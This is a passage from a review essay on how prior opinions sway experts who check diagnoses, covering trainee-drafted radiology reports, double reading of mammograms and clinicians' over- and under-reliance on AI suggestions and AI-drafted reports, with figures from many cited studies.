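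The early-stopping explanation should carry over to reviewing drafts, and the effect might be stronger. In an experiment that Adamo and colleagues describe, people who did not expect a second target spent less time searching for one. A reviewer whose drafts are usually complete has good reason not to expect more findings. However, the same would be true when a draft reports a normal scan. There is no first finding in that case, so any extra misses would come from trusting the draft.

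If a draft lists one nodule, the bias towards similar targets should make an omitted second nodule easier for a reviewer to notice than an omitted fracture. The explanation based on attention and memory is harder to apply. Checking a listed nodule probably takes less effort than finding and describing it, which should leave more attention for the rest of the scan. But the draft keeps the listed findings in view, and people in the laboratory did better when the first target disappeared. The attentional blink is probably irrelevant, because it lasts less than a second and a reviewer takes much longer to move between the text and the scan. If the more recent results apply, reviewers would add fewer missing findings to drafts that already list something, but also fewer false ones.

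*Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007) came close to testing the first of the two differences. In the study, 16 readers viewed 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, which simulated software pointed out every time. Readers did not have to find the nodule themselves, but they still did worse on the native lesions when it was present, with the area under the ROC curve falling from 0.68 to 0.65. Their criterion was also somewhat stricter than in earlier experiments without the software (p = 0.052), which Berbaum and colleagues thought might mean that readers searched less.

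This suggests that a finding can interfere with the search for others even when the radiologist didn't make it. The evidence is weak because the drop was small and was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction. The software also marked only one spot and gave no assessment of the rest of the image, so the experiment did not test what happens when a draft implies that everything else is normal.

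Researchers could separate the two influences by using pairs of scans that show the same fracture. One scan would also show a nodule, and its draft would list the nodule but omit the fracture. The other would have no nodule, and its draft would report a normal scan. If reviewers missed the fracture more often in the first scan, the listed finding would be the cause. If they missed it equally often in both, but more often than people reading without drafts, the cause would be the draft's apparent completeness.

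All of these predictions concern errors of omission. Satisfaction of search does not explain why a reviewer would leave an invented effusion in a report, although the invented effusion could act as a first finding and lead the reviewer to miss a real one. Hollingworth and colleagues note that these misses are especially serious when the first finding is a false positive and the missed one is malignant. A reviewer who corrects one mistake in a draft might also become less likely to notice the next. That would rarely matter for chest X-ray reports, where a faulty draft usually has only one wrong sentence, but it could matter for a long legal brief with several invented citations.

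## Do senior radiologists miss errors in reports that trainees drafted?

In the radiology department that *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* describes, a trainee dictates a report, goes through the case with a senior radiologist, corrects the text and sends it for proofreading. The senior radiologist then edits and signs it. At night the conversation often drops out: the trainee reads the scan alone, other doctors act on that reading, and a senior radiologist checks it in the morning. (American hospitals call the trainee a resident and the senior radiologist an attending. British hospitals call the senior radiologist a consultant.)

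Radiologists may repeat a colleague's reading, an error known as satisfaction of report. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1967 monograph by Smith, who called it alliterative error. Smith thought that radiologists who read an earlier report before forming their own view tend to agree with it, whether it missed an abnormality or overstated a harmless one.

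### What a discrepancy rate measures

Hospitals usually judge trainees' drafts by the discrepancy rate, the share of drafts where the senior radiologist disagrees with the trainee. Geijer and Geijer (2018) reviewed 46 studies of double reading, in which a second person reads the same images, and found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22%.

Part of that range comes from differences in what studies count. *Etiology and disposition associated with radiology discrepancies on emergency department patients* (2019) gives an even lower figure, 174 discrepancies in 81,201 off-hours examinations at one Pennsylvania hospital, or 0.21%. But it counted a disagreement only if the emergency department had already sent the patient home, while the 81,201 examinations included patients who stayed. *Radiology resident preliminary reporting* gives a major discrepancy rate of 1.7% in a programme where 93 trainees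 reported 416,413 studies. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) counted every difference that a senior radiologist noted in 993 overnight CT and MRI reports in Nottingham, and found 144 (14.5%), of which 56 could have changed the patient's treatment.

A low rate can mean that trainees make few errors or that senior radiologists find few of them. Leaving aside false alarms and drafts with several errors:

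discrepancy rate = share of drafts with an error × detection rate

If 2% of a hospital's drafts contained an error and its senior radiologists caught 85% of them, the hospital would record a discrepancy rate of 1.7%, and errors would remain in 0.3% of signed reports. A hospital where 8.5% of drafts contained an error and senior radiologists caught 20% of them would record the same discrepancy rate, but errors would remain in 6.8% of signed reports. The Pennsylvania study cites its low discrepancy rate as support for letting experienced trainees work off-hours without direct supervision. That conclusion depends on the senior radiologists having caught most of the errors, which the study did not test.

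Dean and colleagues call their discrepancies "consultant-perceived". They found no documented harm to the patients two years later. But they followed up only the reports that senior radiologists had disagreed with, so they would not have found patients harmed by an error that both the trainee and the senior radiologist missed.

In their data, senior radiologists did find some errors of omission. Of the 56 discrepancies that could have changed treatment, 45 were findings the trainee had not mentioned. Omissions may still be hard to catch, because trainees may have left out many more findings that the senior radiologists also missed.

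### The rate depends on who checks

*Attending Radiologist Variability and Its Effect on Radiology Resident Discrepancy Rates* (Wildenberg, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of on-call reports by trainees at the same stage of training. Senior radiologists varied widely in how readily they recorded a significant discrepancy. A trainee's discrepancy rate therefore depends partly on who checks the reports, and Wildenberg and colleagues concluded that comparing these rates is unlikely to show which trainees perform best.

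Wildenberg and colleagues also simulated trainees of identical, average ability. On chest CT, the simulated trainees' rates had a standard deviation of 1.67 percentage points, compared with 2.31 among the real trainees. They interpret these simulations as showing a large effect of senior radiologists' habits. However, chance alone would produce a spread of about 1.67 points, because the average trainee had read only 103 chest CTs and the simulated rate was about 3%. The direct comparison of senior radiologists is better evidence that the checker matters.

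Some of this variation may arise because two people can notice the same slip and disagree about whether it should be recorded as a formal discrepancy. *What factors affect the discrepancy rate between preliminary resident interpretations* makes a similar point about nine senior neuroradiologists, whose training covered writing reports but not grading their disagreements with other people's.

Workload may matter too. Richard Sharpe and colleagues compared 15,659 drafts with the signed versions at Thomas Jefferson University Hospitals and found that senior radiologists who interpreted more cases made fewer edits, according to AuntMinnie's *Can the editing process of residents' preliminary reports be improved?* These radiologists may have skimmed the drafts, or they may have corrected the serious errors and left the wording alone. Wildenberg and colleagues found no significant link between how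 many drafts a senior radiologist checked and how often they recorded a discrepancy. That fits the second explanation slightly better, although the studies took place at different hospitals.

Another group at Thomas Jefferson measured the share of characters that changed between a trainee's draft and the signed report. According to AuntMinnie's *Measuring report changes helps track resident performance*, this share fell as trainees gained experience, and the group proposed using it to track their progress. But it would also fall if senior radiologists came to trust a trainee and checked less carefully.

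### Reading the scan again without the report

To count the errors that reviewers miss, someone has to read the scan again without knowing what the report says. Howlett, Drinkwater and colleagues (2017), in *The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT in adult patients*, organised such an audit of 4,931 patients across 109 British radiology departments. They told the auditors, senior radiologists at the same hospitals, to interpret each scan before looking at the reports.

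The auditors found major discrepancies in 4.6% of trainees' drafts and 2.9% of the reports that senior radiologists added after reviewing a draft. If these had been the same patients, the reviewers would have removed a little over a third of the major errors, which is a low detection rate. Yet the reviewed reports were about as accurate as those that on-site senior radiologists wrote themselves, which had major discrepancies in 3.1% of cases.

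The comparison is rough because the groups contained different patients. Senior radiologists also reviewed drafts by off-site radiologists, 8.7% of which had major discrepancies, so they may have removed a larger share of errors than the simple subtraction suggests. Even so, the audit shows no sign that reviewed reports were worse than ones senior radiologists would have written alone. But correct findings in the drafts could have offset errors the reviewers missed.

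### Half the errors from a fifth of the reports

Nanapragasam, Bhatnagar and Birchall (2018), in *Trainee radiologist reports as a source of confirmation bias in radiology*, reached a more worrying result by starting from reports that had turned out to be wrong. They took the 100 most recent cases that a specialist neuroradiology service had discussed at its discrepancy forum, a meeting where radiologists review errors. Trainees had drafted 18% of the service's reports, and senior radiologists had written the other 82% alone. But 52% of the erroneous reports had begun as trainee drafts. Per report, the ratio is:

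(0.52 ÷ 0.18) ÷ (0.48 ÷ 0.82) ≈ 4.9

Reports that a trainee drafted and a senior radiologist checked were almost five times as likely to appear among the forum's errors as reports that a senior radiologist wrote alone. Nanapragasam and colleagues think the likely cause is confirmation bias, where the draft leads the senior radiologist to miss things it does not mention.

The ratio does not measure that bias, because it also rises with the number of errors in the drafts. Suppose 1% of the reports that senior radiologists write alone contain an error, compared with 4.9% of the reports that trainees drafted. If 10% of drafts contain an error that the senior radiologist would have avoided alone, the reviewers must have let through about 39% of those errors to produce the extra 3.9 points. If only 5% of drafts contain one, they must have let through 78%.

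The two groups of scans probably differed as well. Out-of-hours scans made up 18% of the service's work and 36% of the errors, so they were about 2.6 times as likely as other scans to result in an error. This difference is too small to explain a ratio of 4.9 by itself, but trainees may also have drafted reports on sicker patients or harder scans. Radiologists might also bring trainees' cases to the forum more often because those cases are useful for teaching.

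With only 100 cases, sampling error alone gives the ratio a range of roughly 3 to 7, which is still a clear excess of errors among trainee-drafted reports. The larger uncertainty is how much of that excess comes from the senior radiologist reading the draft.

### Seeing a colleague's diagnosis

Errors also persist when radiologists read a patient's later scans. AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams* reports that radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination in 196 of the 656 cases (30%) that Kim and Mansfield collected. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 43-year-old woman whose mammogram showed calcium deposits that a radiologist judged benign in 2015. Five years later, a different radiologist noticed that the deposits had slowly increased and looked suspicious, and a biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form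 of breast cancer, in an area previously considered stable.

Some of these abnormalities may have been hard to see, whatever the earlier report said. To isolate the influence of a colleague's opinion, researchers have to randomly assign which readers see it.

In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), Joann Elmore, Kathleen Kerr and colleagues tested how seeing an earlier diagnosis affects pathologists who diagnose skin biopsies. The 149 pathologists each interpreted 18 biopsies, which ranged from benign to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, they interpreted the same slides again. Nobody told them the slides were the same, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*. For a random subset of the slides, they saw another pathologist's real diagnosis,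 which was always more severe or less severe than their own earlier one. For the rest, they were told only that no earlier diagnosis was available.

Pathologists who saw a more severe earlier diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own as those who saw no earlier diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). Seeing a less severe one made them 1.38 times as likely to lower it (1.19 to 1.59). The pattern was similar among pathologists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all.

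Some of these changes turned right answers into wrong ones. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reports that when a pathologist's first answer had been correct, seeing a more severe diagnosis nearly doubled the risk of switching to a more severe and therefore incorrect one (relative risk 1.96). But every diagnosis the pathologists saw disagreed with their own, so those who had been right always saw a wrong one. The trial is strong evidence that experts shift towards a colleague's opinion, but it does not show that seeing such opinions makes them less accurate in ordinary practice, where the colleague's diagnosis may usually be right. Kerr also suggested that the effects were large because these biopsies are especially difficult.

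### One million mammograms with two readers

Breast screening in England provides a much larger comparison from everyday work. Two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. At some centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision, while at others the software displays only the word "Entered". If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to recall the woman.

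Cooper and colleagues used data on 1,119,191 women at 43 centres to compare second readings made with and without access to the first reader's decision. The data came from CO-OPS, a trial of the order in which readers view mammograms, so it did not randomise whether the second reader could see the first decision. The second reader could not see it for 34.2% of the women.

| | Second reader could see the first decision | Second reader could not see it |
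|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls the woman when the first reader did* | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| Second reader recalls the woman when the first reader did not* | 2.32% | 2.33% |
| Women recalled after any arbitration | 4.16% | 3.96% |
| Women with a cancer found after any arbitration | 0.86% | 0.88% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 20.6% | 22.1% |

*Estimates from a statistical model, for women at their first screening.

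Second readers who could not see the first decision rejected 30.2% of the first reader's recalls, compared with 25.3% for those who could. Seeing the decision therefore removed about one in six of these disagreements. Cases where both readers agree usually skip arbitration, so if the second reader goes along with a wrong recall, nobody else may get the chance to decide that the woman doesn't need more tests.

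Recalls were less common when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. The odds of recall were about 8% lower for a 60-year-old at her first screening (odds ratio 0.923, 95% credible interval 0.864 to 0.986) and about 13% lower for a woman of the same age who had been screened before (odds ratio 0.871).

Readers did not seem to copy decisions not to recall. Second readers recalled about 2.3% of the women whom the first reader had not recalled, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. This is the study's closest parallel to a draft that misses a finding. However, first readers passed about 95% of women, so second readers learned little from seeing an all-clear. A trainee's detailed report that lists every organ as normal might be more persuasive.

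Hiding the first reader's decision from the second made no clear difference to cancer detection. The odds ratio was 1.029 in favour of hiding it, with an interval from 0.970 to 1.089. At the study's detection rate of about 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women, that interval runs from about 0.3 fewer to 0.8 more cancers detected per 1,000 when the decision was hidden. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible and could still matter across a national programme. Including cancers that appeared within three years of screening did not reveal a difference either. Screening caught 82.4% of all these cancers when the second reader could not see the first decision and 82.6% when they could.

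A null result for cancer detection doesn't rule out bias. Readers copied decisions to recall women, and most recalled women do not have cancer, so the copying mainly added unnecessary tests. When a second reader wrongly rejects a recall, arbitrators can reinstate it, which limits the harm. The null result therefore applies to a system with a further check, whereas a senior radiologist who signs a trainee's report is often the last person to check it.

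A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, shows how much the rule for handling disagreements matters. In that programme, either reader's decision was enough to recall a woman, so the second reader could change the outcome only by recalling a woman whom the first had passed. Screening caught 83.1% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 75.5% when they could. Recalls were also more common when the decision was hidden (3.3% against 2.9%), the opposite of the English pattern. The lower sensitivity when the decision was visible suggests that some second readers went along with an all-clear, contrary to what Cooper and colleagues found.

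In the English comparison, first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their decisions, by 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.45 among second readers. A first reader cannot copy a decision that does not exist yet, so more than half of the gap among second readers may have come from something other than copying, such as more experienced staff at the centres that hid decisions. First readers may also have behaved differently because they knew a colleague would see their choice. But the lower recall rate also appeared in an analysis of the six centres that used both arrangements (odds ratio 0.883), where differences between centres should matter less.

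The evidence that second readers copied recalls is harder to explain in other ways. Where first readers' decisions were hidden from second readers, about 15.8% of the women whom first readers recalled turned out to have cancer, compared with 14.5% where the decisions were visible. First readers' recalls were thus correct slightly more often where they were hidden, so second readers should have agreed with them more often there, but they agreed less often.

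### Trainees' marks on mammograms

Second readers in the CO-OPS data saw a decision, not a draft. Yee's *How do radiology residents affect mammography reads?* describes a 2016 study by Jeffrey Hawley and colleagues that was closer to signing off on a draft. At Ohio State University, trainees dictated draft interpretations of screening mammograms and marked the areas they thought needed further tests. Senior radiologists then reviewed the mammograms with them. Hawley's team compared 19,631 of these readings with 28,283 that the same six senior radiologists had done alone.

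The recall rate was 18.0% with a trainee and 14.7% without one, and it was significantly higher with a trainee for four of the six senior radiologists. The extra recalls did not lead to more diagnoses. Senior radiologists found 5.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with a trainee and 5.7 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 29 of every 1,000 women recalled had cancer when a trainee took part, compared with about 39 when the senior radiologist worked alone.

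Hawley and colleagues suggest several ways a trainee could have caused this. The senior radiologist might adopt what the trainee says or writes, treat an area as suspicious because it is marked, or stick with a first impression that came from the trainee. These explanations fit the English data, where readers followed colleagues who had called something abnormal. But Hawley's study did not assign trainees to mammograms at random. It also cannot separate the influence of the draft from that of the trainee's presence, since senior radiologists may be more cautious when teaching. Both recall rates were also well above the recommended 5% to 12%, possibly because three of the senior radiologists had just finished their specialist training.

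In both mammography studies, the effect is clearest for false findings that a colleague has already raised. An invented effusion in a draft report is a similar error, but a reader deciding whether to recall a woman has a reason to be cautious that a radiologist checking a draft does not always have.

### What a trainee offers besides the draft

A senior radiologist usually knows something about the person who wrote the draft. In the programme described in *Radiology resident preliminary reporting*, senior radiologists had scored an average of 2,746 reports by each trainee by the end of training. The rate of major discrepancies fell from 1.8% among the least experienced trainees to 1.5% among the most experienced, and ranged from 0.6% for ultrasound to 3.7% for MRI. With these records, a reviewer could spend more time on a beginner's MRI report than on an experienced trainee's ultrasound report.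 Like any discrepancy rate, though, these rates include only the errors that reviewers noticed.

The reviewer can also talk to the trainee. A trainee who hesitated over a faint shadow can point to it, even if the report is worded confidently. In the department that reviews cases jointly, trainees can also use a tool that tracks the changes senior radiologists make to their drafts, so they can learn from the corrections.

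Drafting software may lack both a stable track record and a way to show uncertainty. A hospital can score the software's reports as it would a trainee's, but an update may change how often the software makes errors and which kinds it makes. Unless the designers have built in some indication of uncertainty, a very uncertain line can look just like the rest.

A confident trainee can also sway a senior radiologist in conversation, before the senior radiologist has looked at the scan. Hawley and colleagues suggest that senior radiologists should interpret the mammogram alone before reading the trainee's report.

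## Does an AI's first opinion sway experts?

Software was marking suspicious areas on mammograms long before it could draft a report. American hospitals widely adopted these programs, known as computer-aided detection. Pesapane recounts in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues reported one possible reason: readers of mammograms missed cancers that the software had failed to mark. They may have taken the absence of a mark to mean that the area was normal.

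If a mark, a score or a suggested diagnosis can change an expert's conclusion, a full draft report probably can too, because it contains much more.

### Following a wrong rating

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond when an AI gives a wrong answer. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

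Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

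These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so they overstate the harm if right suggestions helped. Dratsch and colleagues also simulated the AI, and its 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists can be swayed by wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in a clinic. A lower error rate would not necessarily make the effect smaller, since people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

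A smaller experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, used a real AI system and subtler errors. Six breast radiologists rated 200 mammograms after the researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong rating before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it only after an initial reading, they changed their answer to match it in 33.9%. The second figure is stronger evidence of influence because it includes only cases where the radiologist abandoned a correct answer, while the first may include mistakes they would have made anyway.

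The least experienced radiologists were again the most susceptible, although each experience group had only two people. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern among trainees. In that simulation, trainees chose the right next step for 84.0% of patients when the AI's risk estimate was accurate and for 67.3% when it was wrong. Those early in their training accounted for most of the decline.

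### Cancers that the AI did not mark

A missing mark is the closest equivalent to an error of omission in a draft.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme interpret 60 mammograms without AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Six weeks later, they interpreted the same mammograms with a commercial AI system that scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored at least 10.

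Forty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI had failed to mark it in 14 of them. On these 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it, or about ten cancers compared with five or six.

Radiologists' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points, which is 45% of the unaided figure. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) misreports this as unaided radiologists having 32% higher sensitivity. Their sensitivity was 32 percentage points higher, which is an 82% difference relative to the lower figure.

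When the AI marked something suspicious on a mammogram without cancer, however, readers raised fewer false alarms than they did without AI. The AI had falsely marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer. On these, the readers' median specificity, or the share they correctly judged normal, rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The English screening data showed the opposite pattern, with second readers tending to go along with a colleague's recall.

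Hall's article concludes that radiologists are reasonably good at judging when to distrust a mark. However, they got more than 60% of these normal mammograms wrong, and they may have been following the AI after all. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding without AI, but only two did with it. The AI had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. These low scores may have reassured readers who had been suspicious.

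Alternatively, readers may have adopted a stricter criterion when they had AI, which would explain both results. The order of the readings could also have contributed, because everyone read the cases first without AI and then again with it.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the normal mammograms that the AI falsely marked, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie instead reports that the shorter fixations occurred on the missed cancers. Fixations did not change when the AI was right, so the order of the readings is less likely to explain the difference.

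In a passage that Hall quotes, Taib attributes the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while detection fell by nearly half. An average fixation rate also cannot show whether readers looked at the cancer. In the eye-tracking work on satisfaction of search, radiologists had often looked for several seconds at the lesions they missed. Some readers in this study may also have looked at an unmarked cancer and judged it harmless.

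In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers and colleagues, 2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas of the mammogram and less at the rest of the breast. They also became better at detecting cancer. But this shift of attention would presumably do harm if the cancer were in an area the AI had not marked. The shift may not happen with every kind of image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, readers who saw AI marks took longer and looked at more of the lungs.

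Taib and colleagues deliberately chose many mammograms that the AI had misread, so their test cannot show whether AI helps or harms screening overall. Better evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes. It randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

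Between screenings, 1.55 women per 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer when radiologists used AI, compared with 1.76 when they did not. If AI had led radiologists to overlook many cancers they would otherwise have caught, the rate should have been higher with AI, so there was no sign that they missed more cancers overall. Radiologists could still have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, as long as it helped them find at least as many others.

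Developers could leave fewer cancers unmarked by lowering the score at which the AI marks a region, but this would add false marks and slow readers down. In the study by Taib and colleagues, median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

### Do explanations protect against a biased model?

Explanations might help if experts follow wrong predictions because they cannot see how the AI reached them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

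Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model, and others with predictions from a model that was systematically biased, meaning that it made consistent rather than random errors. Some predictions also came with an explanation based on the X-ray. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results:

| Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy | Without explanation | With explanation |
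|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working alone. Explanations reduced this loss by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased against particular groups of patients, so they may not have known what to look for.

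The loss from the biased model was about four times the gain from the standard one. Without explanations, clinicians would still do better on average with AI than without it if fewer than about one in five predictions came from the biased model. The harm would fall on the patients whom the model systematically misjudged.

Explanations seemed to work much better in the experiment with the six breast radiologists. They later rated the mammograms again with heatmaps showing the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI. The share of cases in which they followed a wrong rating fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the AI's rating first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they saw it second.

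The heatmaps may not have caused all of this improvement, because the session with heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice. The researchers had also altered the AI's ratings by hand, while the heatmaps presumably still reflected its original analysis, so a heatmap might have looked inconsistent with the altered rating. When an AI makes a real mistake, its heatmap may instead look consistent with the wrong answer and make that answer more convincing.

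### Giving good predictions too little weight

An accurate AI system deserves some weight, so experts who follow its wrong advice do not necessarily trust it too much. To show over-reliance, researchers have to compare experts' decisions with the best decisions they could have made with the same information.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, made this comparison with professional radiologists and found the opposite problem. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also wrongly treated the predictions as statistically independent of their own information. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

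Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why these are separate mistakes:

updated odds = radiologist's own odds × likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction

An AI prediction's likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI makes that prediction for patients with the disease than for patients without it. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the prediction were independent of the radiologist's reading, the odds would rise to 6 to 4, or 60%.

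But the AI may be responding partly to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. If the prediction therefore adds less information and its likelihood ratio falls to 3, the correct chance is 43%. A radiologist who assumed independence would overshoot to 60%, while one who underweighted the prediction might stop at 30%. Someone who made both mistakes could end up near 43% by luck. They would still give the prediction too little weight when the AI had detected something they had missed, because it would then deserve its full weight.

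Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually assign each case to either a radiologist or AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

Doctors may also underuse language models. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to work through six complex cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with access and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but the trial did not test which explanation was right.

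Underweighting AI seems to conflict with the finding that readers miss more cancers when the AI does not mark them. The online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) suggests how both could happen. People responded too little to AI predictions, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a member of the research team attributed most of the underresponse to overconfidence, saying people acted as if their own information was much more accurate than it was.

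If radiologists behave the same way, a confident all-clear could lead them to search an image less thoroughly and then trust what they found too much. They would miss cancers that the AI had not marked and dismiss some of its correct marks. This is only a possible explanation, since the fact-checkers were not radiologists.

### Does the label "AI" matter?

Pathologists and mammogram readers also tend to follow their colleagues, so AI may sway them just as any second opinion would. Researchers can test this by giving people identical advice and changing only who they are told it came from.

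Sánchez describes a 2021 experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. The label can still affect what people think of the advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that in another study, both groups of readers rated advice from an AI above advice from a human expert.

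A much larger experiment found that the label mattered for only one kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

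The researchers also randomised whether teachers were told that the suggested grade came from a colleague or from an AI. Each teacher then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the grade at 5 would be 3 points away.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
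|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested grade too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Suggested grade too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less fully when they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining gap was 22% larger when teachers thought the grade was an AI's, a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' age, subject, region and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%.

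The label made no clear difference for lenient grades. The confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between lenient and harsh grades. Under both labels, teachers who saw a lenient grade ended up further from the fair grade than teachers who saw a harsh one.

Teachers had a list of correct answers, so they did not have to search for the error. The label therefore probably affected their willingness to overrule a grade more than their ability to tell that it was wrong. Someone checking a draft report has to find the error first, and Goulas and colleagues did not test whether the label affects that search.

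It is also unclear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect for harsh grades to teachers seeing the AI as more able, and 47% to their seeing it as more responsible. The shares total more than 100% because they were estimated separately. But teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

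The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences between groups are uncertain. The teachers as a whole were not enthusiastic about letting AI grade students, with an average willingness of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. They could therefore defer slightly more to an AI's harsh grade without favouring AI grading in general.

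The label's effect was small compared with the 3-point error in the suggested grade. Teachers who thought a harsh grade came from a colleague were still 1.38 points from the fair grade on average. Some of that distance may come from anchoring on the suggested 5, and some may reflect how teachers would have graded the exercise anyway. The experiment cannot separate the two, because every teacher saw a suggested grade.

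## Are radiology reports better or worse when an AI drafts them?

In the hospitals that Huang and colleagues studied, an AI model receives each X-ray as soon as the examination ends, together with an earlier image for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. It writes a draft report in a median of three seconds and places it in the radiologists' usual dictation software. The radiologist looks at the images, edits the draft and signs it.

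The model presumably uses the radiologist's name to match that person's usual wording. This saves editing, but it could also make an error look like the radiologist's own writing. Radiologists made a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of draft on chest X-rays and 63 on other X-rays. These counts include rewording as well as corrected diagnoses, so they don't measure how many errors the radiologists found.

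### A pilot with seeded errors

In an early test of AI drafting, a 2024 pilot by Acosta and colleagues compared drafts of chest CT reports with a standard template. They had GPT-4 write the drafts from the scans' original reports so they could choose which drafts would contain errors. One of the three readers was a qualified radiologist and the other two were trainees. The median reporting time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 seconds with the drafts.

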